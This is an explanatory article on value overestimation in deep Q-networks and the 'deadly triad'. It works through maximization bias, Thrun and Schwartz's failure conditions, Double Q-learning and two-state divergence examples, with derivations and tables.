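# Value overestimation in deep Q-networks and the deadly triad: what has been measured and how much instability it explains

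## How a deep Q-network learns values, and what can go wrong with them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is one of the standard methods. A neural network predicts how much reward will follow from each available action, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest prediction. Researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind developed the method on Atari video games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) applied it to seven games, and *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) extended it to 49.

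DQN trains on targets that it computes partly from its own predictions, which can lead to two faults. First, each target contains a maximum over noisy predictions, which is biased upward. Second, the predictions can grow without limit when a shared network trains on its own predictions with data from policies other than the one it is learning about. Both faults can be proved possible mathematically, but how much of the instability in real training runs comes from each has to be measured. Interpreting those measurements requires a clear definition of a Q-value and of what makes one "too high".

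### States, actions and Q-values

At each step, the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r and moves to a next state s'. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The agent's goal is a high return, which is the sum of its future rewards, with later ones counting for less. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then following a given policy. The optimal Q-value is the highest that any policy can achieve.

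Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a small example. Three cells stand in a column, s1 at the top and s3 at the bottom, and the agent can move up or down. Past each end of the column lies a terminal state, where the episode stops. Stepping off the bottom pays 1 and every other move pays 0. With γ = 0.9 the optimal Q-values are:

| State | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0 | 0.81 |
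| s2 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| s3 | 0.81 | 1 |

Moving down from s3 earns the reward at once. Moving down from s2 is worth 0.9 because the reward is one step further away, and moving down from s1 is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Moving up from s3 takes the agent back to s2 and delays the reward. The greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest Q-value, goes down in every cell. With γ = 1, both actions in s2 would be worth 1 because the agent can eventually reach the bottom either way, so the values would not favor the faster route.

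### The Q-learning update

An agent does not start out with this table. Q-learning builds it from experience. After each move the agent computes a target,

target = r + γ max Q(s', a'),

where the maximum runs over the actions a' available in the next state, and then shifts its estimate part of the way towards that target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [target − Q(s, a)].

The step size η sets how far. If s' is terminal, no further reward can follow and the target is just r.

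Murphy starts every estimate at 0 and sets η = 1. In the first episode the agent moves around until it steps off the bottom, so Q(s3, down) becomes 1. No other estimate changes, because every other target was 0. In the second episode the agent moves down from s2 to s3. The reward is 0 and the highest estimate in s3 is now 1, so the target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and Q(s2, down) rises from 0 to 0.9. (With η = 0.1 it would have risen to 0.09.) In the third episode the same arithmetic gives Q(s1, down) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

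The agent got its value for s2 from its own estimate for s3, without having seen a reward in s2. This is called bootstrapping, and it passes on errors as well as correct values. If the agent had wrongly estimated Q(s3, down) at 1.5, the same updates would have set the value of s2 to 1.35 and that of s1 to about 1.22.

Q-learning is also off-policy, because its target uses the value of the greedy next action, whatever the agent actually does next. The agent can therefore explore, usually with an ε-greedy rule that picks a random action with a small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the optimal Q-values with probability 1, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and stores each Q-value separately. An Atari game has too many possible screens for separate storage, so DQN doesn't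 meet the second condition and the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

### The network built for Atari

An Atari frame measures 210 by 160 pixels. DQN shrinks it to an 84 by 84 greyscale image and stacks the four most recent images, because a single one doesn't show everything the agent needs, such as which way a ball is moving. In the 2015 version, this stack passes through three convolutional layers, which scan it with small filters, and then a layer of 512 units. The network outputs one Q-value for each legal action, of which there are 4 to 18 depending on the game. A single pass gives all the Q-values for a screen, so finding the greedy action or the maximum in the target takes little computation. The design and settings are the same for every game, but each game gets its own network. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on one game could not play another well.

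Mnih and colleagues illustrate the network's outputs with a moment from Pong. As the ball approaches, all actions have values of around 0.7. When the paddle has to start moving up to meet the ball, the value of "up" stays high while the value of "down" drops to −0.9, because moving down would make the agent miss the ball and lose a point.

During training the agent plays ε-greedily, with ε falling from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames. Each step adds a transition (s, a, r, s') to a replay buffer, which holds roughly the latest million. The training procedure draws 32 transitions at random from the buffer and adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the average of

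[r + γ max Q(s', a'; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ)]².

Random draws help because consecutive frames are nearly identical, so training on them in order would repeat almost the same update many times. The buffer also dampens a feedback loop between the policy and its training data. If the policy came to favour moving left, fresh data would come mostly from the left of the screen, and if the preference flipped, the data would shift to the right. The buffer's contents change more slowly because they come from many past versions of the policy.

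The symbol θ⁻ stands for the weights of the target network, an older copy of the main network that is used only to compute targets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) uses settings from the 2015 work that refresh this copy every 10,000 steps. The 2013 algorithm had no separate target network. Because the screens s and s' look much alike, an adjustment that raised Q(s, a) would often raise the Q-values in s' too, and the target would rise with the estimate. Murphy describes the network as "chasing its own tail". Using an older copy delays this feedback but doesn't remove it, since each refresh also copies any errors the main network has picked up since the last one.

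### Clipped rewards and the limit of 100

Score scales vary widely between Atari games, so Mnih and colleagues clipped every reward during training to lie between −1 and 1. This let them use one learning rate for all the games, but it kept the agent from distinguishing small rewards from large ones. They set the discount factor γ to 0.99.

These two choices put a limit on every true Q-value. The best imaginable game pays a reward of 1 on every step for ever, and its return is

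S = 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + …

Everything after the first term equals 0.99 × S, so S = 1 + 0.99 S, which gives S = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. In general, the upper limit is 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, no policy can have a return above 100 or, by the same argument, below −100. Realistic returns are much smaller. For example, an agent that earns a reward of 1 on every tenth step has a return of about 10.

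The network can exceed this limit because its last layer is linear and can output any number. We can therefore tell that an estimate of 250 is wrong in any Atari game under these settings, without knowing the true value. An estimate of 60 is also badly wrong if the agent will actually collect 10, but we can't detect that error from the limit because 60 is below 100. We can't detect it directly from the on-screen score either, because Q-values estimate clipped and discounted rewards, not game points.

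### Where the deadly triad sits in DQN

Value estimates can diverge when a method combines bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy learning, a combination Sutton and Barto named the "deadly triad". In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) point out that DQN has all three.

In DQN, bootstrapping comes from the term γ max Q(s', a'; θ⁻) in the target, and function approximation comes from the network. An update to a table changes one entry, but an update to the network changes the values of many states at once, possibly including s', the state the target relies on. Learning is off-policy because the targets are computed for the greedy policy while the agent acts ε-greedily, and because the replay buffer supplies transitions from a mixture of older policies.

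The last ingredient, off-policy training, matters because the data may contain too few updates of the value at s' to correct it after an update elsewhere has disturbed it. The disturbance then remains and feeds into the next target. An agent that trains on states as often as its own policy visits them keeps returning to s' and corrects the value there.

Bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy training can each be varied by degree, so an experimenter can change one and measure the effect on the value estimates. A target can sum several real rewards before adding an estimate, which weakens the bootstrapping. The network can be larger or smaller. Some transitions can be sampled from the replay buffer more often than others, which moves the training data further from what the current policy would produce.

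### Four things to keep apart

Overestimation is the amount by which an estimated Q-value exceeds the return that the current greedy policy obtains. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured it for DQN in 2016 by comparing the network's average estimate with the discounted rewards its policy collected when they ran it. Comparing the estimate with the optimal Q-value instead can change even the sign of the error.

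Suppose that, in the same column of cells, the estimates in s2 are 0.5 for down and 0.2 for up, while those in s3 are 0.55 for down and 0.6 for up. The greedy policy moves down from s2 and up from s3, so it alternates between the two cells forever and never earns a reward. Its true return is 0, so the estimate of 0.5 for moving down from s2 is 0.5 too high. The same estimate is 0.4 too low compared with the optimal Q-value of that move, which is 0.9.

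Comparing the estimates with the greedy policy's return is more practical than comparing them with the optimal values, because one can run the policy and add up its rewards, while the optimal values of an Atari game cannot feasibly be computed. But overestimation measured this way can grow either because the estimates rise or because the policy gets worse. When overestimation rises as the score falls, one therefore cannot tell from those two facts alone which caused the other.

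Soft divergence is a cruder condition. It occurs when the absolute value of some estimate exceeds the largest value the task allows, which is 100 in the Atari studies. A run can overestimate heavily without exceeding this limit, as when it estimates 60 and the true value is 10. An estimate of −150 also counts as soft divergence, although it is far too low. A run that exceeds the limit may later return within it.

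Unbounded divergence means that value estimates grow without limit. A finite run cannot prove this, because even an estimate of a million might shrink later. Van Hasselt and colleagues (2018) treated arithmetic overflow, where the computer returns "not a number" instead of a value, as a sign of unbounded divergence.

A collapse in score during training is different from an error in the value estimates, because the score measures how well the agent plays. Bad estimates can cause a collapse, but so can the feedback between policy and data that the replay buffer is meant to dampen. Estimates can also be far too high while the agent plays well.

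### When high estimates change the choice of action

Q-values can be badly wrong and still lead to the right action, because the greedy policy depends only on their order within a state. In s2 the correct values are 0.73 for up and 0.9 for down. If both are overestimated by 5, the agent compares 5.73 with 5.9 and still goes down. If only the value of up is overestimated, by 0.3, the agent compares 1.03 with 0.9 and wrongly goes up. A small error that differs between actions can therefore do more harm than a huge error that is the same for all of them.

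Bootstrapping can turn a harmless error in one state into a harmful one in another. Suppose both estimates in s1 are 0.3 too high and all the others are correct. The agent's choice in s1 does not change. But the next time it moves up from s2, the target is 0.9 × (0.81 + 0.3), or about 1.0, which is higher than the 0.9 for going down. The error, which was the same for both actions in s1, now favours one action in s2. Van Hasselt and colleagues were referring to this mechanism in 2016 when they argued that overestimation and bootstrapping together spread wrong information about which states are better than others.

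Even an error of the same size in every estimate can lead to a wrong policy when updates involve a terminal state. If every estimate in the column is 5 too high, the greedy policy is still correct at first. But moving down from s3 ends the episode, so its target is exactly 1, while the target for moving up is 0.9 × 5.9 = 5.31. After one full update of each action's value, the greedy policy in s3 is to move up, away from the goal.

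Van Hasselt and colleagues distinguish overestimation in Q-learning from deliberate optimism about untried actions, which is a legitimate way to encourage exploration. An exploration bonus goes to states and actions about which the agent is still uncertain, whereas overestimation appears only after an update, in values that the agent now treats as known. When values are stored in a table, Watkins and Dayan's theorem guarantees that these errors will eventually be corrected if the agent keeps trying every action, but there is no such guarantee for a network.

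## The mathematics of upward bias in Q-learning targets

The maximum in a Q-learning target tends to be too high even if the errors in each separate estimate average out to zero.

The same upward bias appears with two dice. Each die averages 3.5, so the higher of the two averages is also 3.5. But the higher of two rolls averages about 4.47 (van Hasselt, 2011, in *Insights in Reinforcement Learning*), because 11 of the 36 combinations contain a six and only one has a highest roll of 1. A Q-learning target should use the highest of the actions' average values. Instead, it uses the highest of the noisy estimates, one per action, which is like treating the higher roll as a die's average.

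### The average error of a maximum

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of the bias for a simple case. Suppose that all n actions in the next state have the same true value, and that the errors in their estimates are independent and uniformly distributed between −ε and ε. The maximum of the estimates then exceeds the true value by M, the largest of the n errors.

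To find the average of M, rescale it to run from 0 to 1 by setting U = (M + ε)/(2ε). The largest error lies below some level only if all n errors do, and the errors are independent, so the probability that U is at most u is uⁿ. The corresponding density is n uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of U is

∫₀¹ u · n uⁿ⁻¹ du = n/(n + 1).

Since M = 2εU − ε, the average of M is

c = 2εn/(n + 1) − ε = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

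The target multiplies the maximum by γ, so it is too high by γc on average. With a single action, c is 0 because there is no choice to make. It is ε/3 with two actions, 2ε/3 with five, and 0.89ε with the 18 actions of the largest Atari action set. c is always below ε because no error is larger than ε.

The value of c depends on the error distribution, but only slightly when there are few actions. If σ is the standard deviation of each error, van Hasselt's figures for the upward bias with ten equally good actions are 1.42σ for uniform errors and 1.55σ for normally distributed ones. For 1,000 actions they are 1.73σ and 3.24σ, because normal errors have no upper limit and the expected largest error keeps growing as actions are added.

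### Why the gap between actions matters

The bias is near γc only when the actions are about equally good. If the best action leads the second best by more than 2ε, their error intervals don't overlap, so the best action always has the highest estimate and its errors average to zero. For two actions with a smaller gap, let D be the gap divided by 2ε. Van Hasselt's calculation for two uniform variables then gives a bias of (1 − D)³ × ε/3 before discounting. A gap half as wide as the error interval cuts the bias to an eighth of its maximum.

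Thrun and Schwartz expected a bias near γc in navigation tasks, where several movements often lead to similarly good places, and a bias closer to zero in games, where few moves are good. Atari games do not fit this description of games very well, because a single action makes little difference in most frames. In the Pong example, all actions had similar values until the paddle had to move.

Decision analysts know the same effect as the optimizer's curse, the name that Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave it. Someone who estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, because a high estimate is partly the result of a favourable error. With three projects of equal value and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the expected disappointment is 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction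 to*, their original article, recalculated how it shrinks as the true values move apart:

| Separation between true values | Expected disappointment | Probability of choosing the best project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

Disappointment is the estimate for the chosen project minus that project's true value, while maximization bias is the same estimate minus the true value of the best project. When the chooser picks a worse project, disappointment exceeds maximization bias by the difference between the two projects' true values.

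Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is a Bayesian method that combines each estimate with prior expectations, which pulls a surprisingly high estimate back down. Unlike in a one-off choice, the inflated maximum in Q-learning goes into a target, and from there into the values of earlier states.

### When the bias reverses the order of values

Thrun and Schwartz worked out when upward bias should stop an agent from learning the best policy. They considered tasks where every move has a fixed outcome and the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. Along the best path, the true values rise towards the goal, as in the column of cells (0.81, 0.9, 1). If the learned values fall towards the goal instead, the agent will generally prefer states further from it.

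In their first case, every update along the path has the maximum average bias. The action that reaches the goal has a value of 1 and no bias, because its target contains no maximum. One step earlier the expected estimate is γ(1 + c), and each estimate before that is γ times the sum of the next one and c. The values keep the right order only if γ(1 + c) is at most 1. Learning should therefore fail when

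γ > 1/(1 + c).

With ε = 0.3 and n = 5, c is 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.2, and the limit on γ is 1/1.2 = 0.833. The following values, worked out from the formula, lie on either side of it:

| Moves left after this one | True value, γ = 0.8 | Learned value, γ = 0.8 | True value, γ = 0.9 | Learned value, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 1.15 |
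| 3 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 1.22 |

With γ = 0.8, the learned values are much too high but still rise towards the goal. With γ = 0.9, they fall towards the goal, so a move three steps before the final one has a higher learned value than the final move. At DQN's discount factor of 0.99, c would have to stay below 0.0101 for the values to keep rising. With 18 actions, errors could then be no more than about 1.1% of the reward for reaching the goal.

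The second case needs only one biased update. Suppose the agent has learned every value on the path correctly except the first. The correct first value is γᴸ and the next one is γᴸ⁻¹, where L is the length of the path. A bias of γc in the first value reverses their order, on average, if the gap between them is smaller than γc. Dividing by γ gives the condition for success:

γᴸ⁻²(1 − γ) ≥ c.

If γ is close to 1, the left side is small because neighbouring states have almost the same value. If γ is low, it is small on a long path because all values far from the goal are close to zero. The best compromise is γ = (L − 2)/(L − 1), and if c is too large even for that, no discount factor will work. For L = 60 the best γ is 58/59, or about 0.983, which makes the left side 0.00629. With five actions c is 2ε/3, so ε has to be below 0.00943. Thrun and Schwartz tabulated this limit on ε for many combinations,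 including these:

| Actions | L = 10 | L = 60 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.0189 | 0.0112 | 0.00110 |
| 5 | 0.065 | 0.0094 | 0.0056 | 0.00055 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.0070 | 0.0041 | 0.00040 |
| No limit | 0.043 | 0.0063 | 0.0037 | 0.00036 |

Path length (L) matters far more than the number of actions. A second table gives the discount factors that can still work with five actions. For ε = 0.3, they range from 0.276 to 0.724 when L is 3, and none can work when L is 4. Halving ε from 0.05 to 0.025 raises the longest workable path from 12 steps to 23.

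Much of the difficulty comes from discounting, which shrinks the difference in value between neighbouring states far from the goal. Thrun and Schwartz therefore suggested replacing discounting with a fixed penalty per step, which would keep that difference the same at any distance from the goal.

### How much depends on the assumptions

These conditions concern average estimates in unfavourable environments. A particular run can have lucky errors, and inflated values can still be in the right order. The conditions also rest on three assumptions that a real network may not meet.

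One assumption is that the errors in the Q-values are independent. Thrun and Schwartz acknowledged that they generally are not, and that the effect of dependence is hard to quantify. Dependence can raise or lower the bias. For two equally good actions with errors distributed uniformly between −ε and ε, the bias is ε/3 if the errors are independent. It is zero if both actions always have the same error, and ε/2 if one error is always the negative of the other, because the maximum is then always too high by the size of the error. DQN computes all its Q-values from one shared layer of 512 units, so the actions in a state probably share part of their error, and that part does not contribute to the bias.

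Another assumption is that the actions have equal values. In a corridor where the agent can only go forward or back, a wrong step adds two moves, so next to the goal, going forward is worth 1 and going back is worth γ². With ε = 0.3 and γ = 0.8, the gap is 0.36, and the formula for two actions gives a bias of 0.0064 instead of the maximum of 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the gap is 0.02 and the bias is 0.09. The assumption of nearly equal values is therefore more realistic than it looks at DQN's discount factor, at least for mistakes that the agent can quickly undo.

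The first failure condition also assumes that the maximum bias recurs at every step of the path. This is a stronger assumption, because a single state with one clearly best action interrupts its build-up. The second condition drops this assumption but requires all the later values to be exactly right. Thrun and Schwartz noted that this apparently favourable starting point is a worst case for their analysis, because correct values leave only a small gap for the bias to overcome.

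### A lower bound without independence

Van Hasselt and colleagues proved in 2016 that some upward error can be unavoidable even when the errors depend on one another. Their theorem concerns a single set of estimates, so it involves no probabilities. Take a state with m ≥ 2 actions that all have the same optimal value V. Suppose that the errors in the estimates add up to zero, but that their average square is C, which is greater than zero. Then

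max Q(s, a) ≥ V + √(C/(m − 1)).

The proof is by contradiction. Write b for √(C/(m − 1)) and suppose that every error is smaller than b.

1. Let k be the number of errors that are zero or positive. At least one error must be negative, because the errors add up to zero without all being zero. So k is at most m − 1.
2. The k non-negative errors add up to less than kb, and their squares add up to less than kb².
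3. The negative errors must cancel the positive ones, so their sizes also add up to less than kb. The squares of a set of positive numbers never add up to more than the square of their sum, so the squares of the negative errors add up to less than k²b².
4. All the squares together therefore come to less than kb² + k²b² = k(k + 1)b². Since k is at most m − 1, this is no more than (m − 1)m × C/(m − 1) = mC. But an average square of C means that the squares add up to exactly mC, which is a contradiction.

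For m = 4 and C = 1, the bound is √(1/3), or about 0.577. Three errors of 0.577 and one of −1.732 meet both conditions, since they add up to zero and their squares add up to 1 + 3 = 4, and their maximum equals the bound. Reversing all the signs keeps both conditions but raises the maximum error to 1.732. Two errors of 1 and two of −1 also meet the conditions, with a maximum error of 1.

The bound falls as m grows, which is compatible with the earlier result that more actions mean more bias. The bound describes the arrangement of errors that produces the least bias, in which nearly all the action values are slightly too high and one is far too low. When van Hasselt and colleagues drew independent normal errors, the average bias rose with the number of actions.

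The theorem applies whether the errors come from random rewards, a network that is too small or unfinished training. Its weak point for DQN is the assumption that the errors in each state add up to zero. If a network underestimates every action by 2, the highest estimate can still be too low. The theorem then guarantees only that the maximum is less wrong than the average.

### Choosing with one set of estimates and valuing with another

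If we knew c, we could subtract it from every target. Thrun and Schwartz suggested such a "pseudo-cost", but it requires an estimate of the bias, which depends on the errors and on the gaps between the actions' values. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) avoids the need to know either by keeping two sets of estimates, A and B, based on separate samples. It uses A to choose the action and B to value it. An action may rank highest in A because of an upward error, but B uses different samples, so the same error does not inflate the action's value there.

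This removes the upward bias but can introduce a downward one. Once A has picked an action, B's estimate for it equals that action's true value on average. No action is truly worth more than the best one, so the double estimator cannot be too high on average, and it is too low if A sometimes picks an inferior action. With two ordinary dice, it gives the correct 3.5 on average because both dice have the same expected value. With one ordinary die and one that always shows six, the maximum of the rolls is always the correct 6. The double estimator averages only about 5.79, because one time in 12 the ordinary die also rolls a six for A and wins the tie.

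For two actions with uniform errors, the double estimator's downward bias is εD(1 − D)², where D is the gap between the actions' true values as a fraction of 2ε. This bias is zero when the actions are equally good and never exceeds about 0.15ε, whereas the upward bias of the ordinary maximum can reach 0.33ε. The two biases are equal in size at D = 1/4, and at wider gaps the double estimator is more biased.

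Double Q-learning applies the idea to tables of Q-values. After each move, the learner picks one of its two tables at random. If it picks A, it finds the action a* with the highest value in A in the next state and makes the update

Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + η [r + γ Q_B(s', a*) − Q_A(s, a)].

If it picks B, the two tables swap roles. The agent can still use all its experience when it acts, for instance by averaging the tables. Van Hasselt proved that both tables converge to the optimal Q-values under conditions much like those for Q-learning, so any underestimation also disappears in the limit.

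Double Q-learning resembles cross-validation, where one part of the data selects a model and another part tests it. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) traces this idea to Stone (1974) and points out that most earlier studies of Double Q-learning examined the bias of only a single update. Over many updates the two tables are not fully separate, since each learns from targets that contain the other's values. The separation is weaker still in Double DQN, because its second set of estimates comes from the target network, which is an older copy of the online network. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial remedy.

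Double Q-learning can be combined with deliberate optimism by starting with high estimates for untried actions. Maximization bias would be a poor substitute for this optimism in guiding exploration, because it is largest where all the actions are equally good and the agent has least to gain by trying a different one.

### How the bias accumulates

So far γc has been the bias of a single update. Now suppose that every state has n equally good actions, and that new errors of the same size disturb the estimates whenever the learner takes a maximum. If all the values are already too high by B, the next round of updates makes them too high by γ(B + c). Starting from zero, the bias is γc after one round, γc + γ²c after two, and in the long run

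B = γc + γ²c + γ³c + … = γc/(1 − γ).

For ε = 0.1, n = 18 and γ = 0.99, c is 0.0895 and the bias settles at 99 × 0.0895, or about 8.9. It reaches 0.85 after 10 rounds, 5.6 after 100 and 8.8 after 500. In DQN, a round takes at least one refresh of the target network. The Atari runs of van Hasselt and colleagues lasted 50 million steps, or 5,000 refreshes, which is long enough for such a bias to build up fully.

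The bias settles even if the errors aren't independent or uniform. If no estimate is off by more than ε, neither is the maximum, and the accumulated inflation can't exceed γε/(1 − γ), which is 9.9 in this example. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) reports an experiment consistent with this, in which Q-learning with zero-mean normal noise added to the Q-values in its targets converged to values above the optimal ones.

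A bounded bias can still be large. With 18 actions and errors of up to 1.14, c is 1.02 and the accumulated bias is about 101. Even if every true value were zero, the estimates would exceed the limit of 100 and count as soft divergence without growing indefinitely. An estimate above 100 alone therefore does not distinguish the deadly triad from maximization bias.

Errors build up mainly in the upward direction because a large enough positive error in any action's value raises the maximum, while a negative error lowers it only if it affects the action that would otherwise have the highest value. In *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, Lee (2026) derived separate upper bounds on how long positive and negative errors can last, and the bound for negative errors is tighter. Lee notes that this evidence is indirect, because a difference between two upper bounds need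 not appear in every run.

When Q-learning stores its values in a table, averaging over more data reduces both the noise and the bias, but the bias can fall extremely slowly. Van Hasselt analysed a single state in which every action leads back to that state and yields a random reward with an average of zero. He set the step size to 1/N at the Nth update, which gives all past targets equal weight, including the inflated early ones. For γ above 1/2, the bias then falls roughly in proportion to 1/N^(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, reducing it by a factor of ten takes about ten billion times as many updates. DQN uses a fixed learning rate, so old targets lose weight faster, but its errors need not shrink towards zero. Thrun and Schwartz expected some error to remain in any approximator with limited memory, such as a neural network of fixed size.

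All of this assumes that the errors do not grow along with the values. As an illustration, suppose instead that they do, so that c is a fixed fraction of the current value V and no longer a fixed amount. If each step pays a reward r, a round of updates replaces V with

r + γ(1 + c)V.

As long as γ(1 + c) is below 1, the values still converge to r/(1 − γ(1 + c)). With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.005, that is about 198r, nearly twice the true value of 100r. Once γ(1 + c) exceeds 1, each round multiplies the existing value by more than 1, so the values grow without limit. With c = 0.02, the factor is 1.0098, and a large value doubles about every 71 rounds.

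The threshold looks the same as Thrun and Schwartz's first failure condition but has a different meaning. In their analysis c is a fixed amount, and crossing the threshold reverses the order of the values but leaves them bounded. With γ = 0.9 and c = 0.2, for example, the values level off at 1.8. In the illustration, the values grow without limit because of the added assumption that larger values bring larger errors, not from taking a maximum alone.

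A shared network could supply such feedback, because raising a value in one state often raises values in the next state too. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes a loop of this kind in the Atari game Alien. After a reward, the maximum in the next state tends to select the same action again, and the target rises further. The paper attributes this bias to generalization between states rather than to the maximum. Such a loop could run even if only one action were available, in which case c would be zero.

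## The mathematics of divergence

Maximization bias levels off as long as the estimation errors stay the same size. In divergence, each update makes the next error larger, which can happen even without noise or a choice of actions.

### Two states and one weight

Van Hasselt and colleagues opened their 2018 study with a two-state example that they credit to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (1997). State s1 always leads to s2, and s2 always leads back to itself. Each state offers one action, and every reward is 0. The learner estimates the value of s1 as w and the value of s2 as 2w, where w is a single adjustable weight. Both true values are 0, so the estimates are exactly right when w = 0.

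The learner uses temporal-difference (TD) learning, which is the Q-learning update without the maximum. After a move it changes w by

α × (target − estimate) × feature,

where α is the step size (η in the earlier update rule). The feature is the amount by which the state's estimate rises when w rises by 1, so it is 1 for s1 and 2 for s2.

Suppose that the learner updates only s1. The target is γ × 2w and the estimate is w, so

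w ← w + α(2γ − 1)w = [1 + α(2γ − 1)]w.

With w = 10, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the target is 19.8 and the error is 9.8, so the update raises w to 10.98. The same update raises the estimate for s2 from 20 to 21.96, which increases the next error to 10.76. Each update multiplies w by 1.098, so after 100 updates w is about 11,500 times its starting value.

If γ is above 1/2, a smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't prevent it. The multiplier is then above 1 for every positive α, as noted in *Off-policy methods with approximation*, a set of lecture slides that reproduces pages from Sutton and Barto's textbook. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls w = 0 a "repelling equilibrium" because w stays at 0 if it starts there but moves away from 0 if it starts at any other value.

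Now suppose that the learner updates both states equally often. The update of s2 has a target of 2γw, an estimate of 2w and a feature of 2, so it contributes 2 × (2γw − 2w) = −4(1 − γ)w. This pulls w towards zero. Adding the contribution of s1 gives

(2γ − 1)w − 4(1 − γ)w = (6γ − 5)w,

which is positive when γ > 5/6. At γ = 0.99, an update of s1 pushes w up by 0.98αw and an update of s2 pulls it down by only 0.04αw. The learner would have to update s2 more than 24 times for every update of s1 to stop the growth.

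Maximization bias plays no part in this divergence, because each state has only one action and the rewards and transitions contain no randomness. Divergence does not require overestimation either. If w starts at −10, it reaches about −115,000 after 100 updates, which is an enormous underestimate.

### Removing one member of the triad

According to the slides, any two members of the deadly triad are safe together. The two-state example shows why for each pair.

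Without bootstrapping, the learner would use the observed return as its target. That return is always 0, so updating s1 changes w by −αw and updating s2 changes it by −4αw. Both updates shrink w, however often the learner updates each state.

The learner can also rely less on bootstrapping by adding up n real rewards before using an estimate. The target for s1 is then γⁿ × 2w, and w grows only if γⁿ > 1/2. At γ = 0.99, growth stops once n reaches 69. With equal updates to both states, w grows only if γⁿ > 5/6, so 19 steps are enough to stop it. *Analysis of Off-Policy n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves more generally that a sufficiently large n prevents divergence with linear approximators.

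Without function approximation, the learner stores the two values separately. If it updates only s1, the estimate for s2 stays at its starting value, say 20, and the estimate for s1 settles at 19.8. Both are wrong, but neither grows further, because updating s1 no longer changes s2. If the learner also updates s2, each update shrinks the estimate for s2, and both estimates go to zero.

Without off-policy data, the learner updates states as often as the process visits them. Here the agent leaves s1 once and then stays in s2 forever, so updates of s2 eventually outweigh the one update of s1. Short episodes don't undo this. Suppose that each step from s2 ends the episode with probability p. The agent then makes 1/p visits to s2 on average, and the last of them has a target of 0. For small step sizes, the expected change in w over an episode is proportional to

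−(1 + 2γ) − 4(1 − γ)/p,

which is negative for every p. Even an episode with a single visit to s2 shrinks w.

On-policy data stop w from growing because the agent must also leave the state with the high estimated value. According to *Off-policy methods with approximation*, that second transition lowers w again unless it leads to a state with an even higher estimated value.

### What on-policy data guarantee

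Tsitsiklis and Van Roy turned this argument into a theorem about linear approximators, which estimate a value as a weighted sum of fixed features. It covers a single fixed policy. For a finite number of states, its conditions are:

- The agent learns from one endless run in which it can get from any state to any other and does not move through them in a fixed cycle.
- No feature is a weighted sum of the others.
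- The step sizes are positive, never increase and are set in advance. Their sum is infinite, but the sum of their squares is finite.

TD learning then converges with probability 1 to a single set of weights.

The proof treats an update as part of a process that first computes the bootstrapped targets and then finds the weights that fit them best. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy measure the distance between two sets of values by averaging the squared differences, with each state weighted by how often the agent visits it. Computing the targets shrinks this distance to at most γ times its previous size, and fitting the weights never increases it. Repeating the two steps therefore converges to one solution.

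If the training data weight the states differently, the fitting stage can push values apart by more than discounting brings them together. In the two-state example both targets are 2γw. A least-squares fit that weights the states equally chooses the new weight w' to minimize

(w' − 2γw)² + (2w' − 2γw)²,

which gives w' = 1.2γw. This exceeds w when γ > 5/6, the same threshold as before. A fit to s2 alone gives w' = γw, which shrinks. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also proved a converse: for any fixed sampling distribution over at least two states, and discount factors in a suitable range, there is a process and a linear approximator for which TD learning diverges.

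The values can still be wrong after convergence. If the features can't represent the true values, the theorem limits the error to 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error that any choice of weights could achieve, which is a factor of 100 at γ = 0.99. A footnote in the paper gives a tighter limit, credited to V. Papavassiliou, which is a factor of about 7.1 for the same γ.

The theorem also leaves out two features of DQN, the first of which is a policy that changes as the values change. In *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, Gordon studied SARSA(0), a relative of Q-learning that learns about the policy it is following. Gordon proved that its weights stay within a bounded region, though they may oscillate forever.

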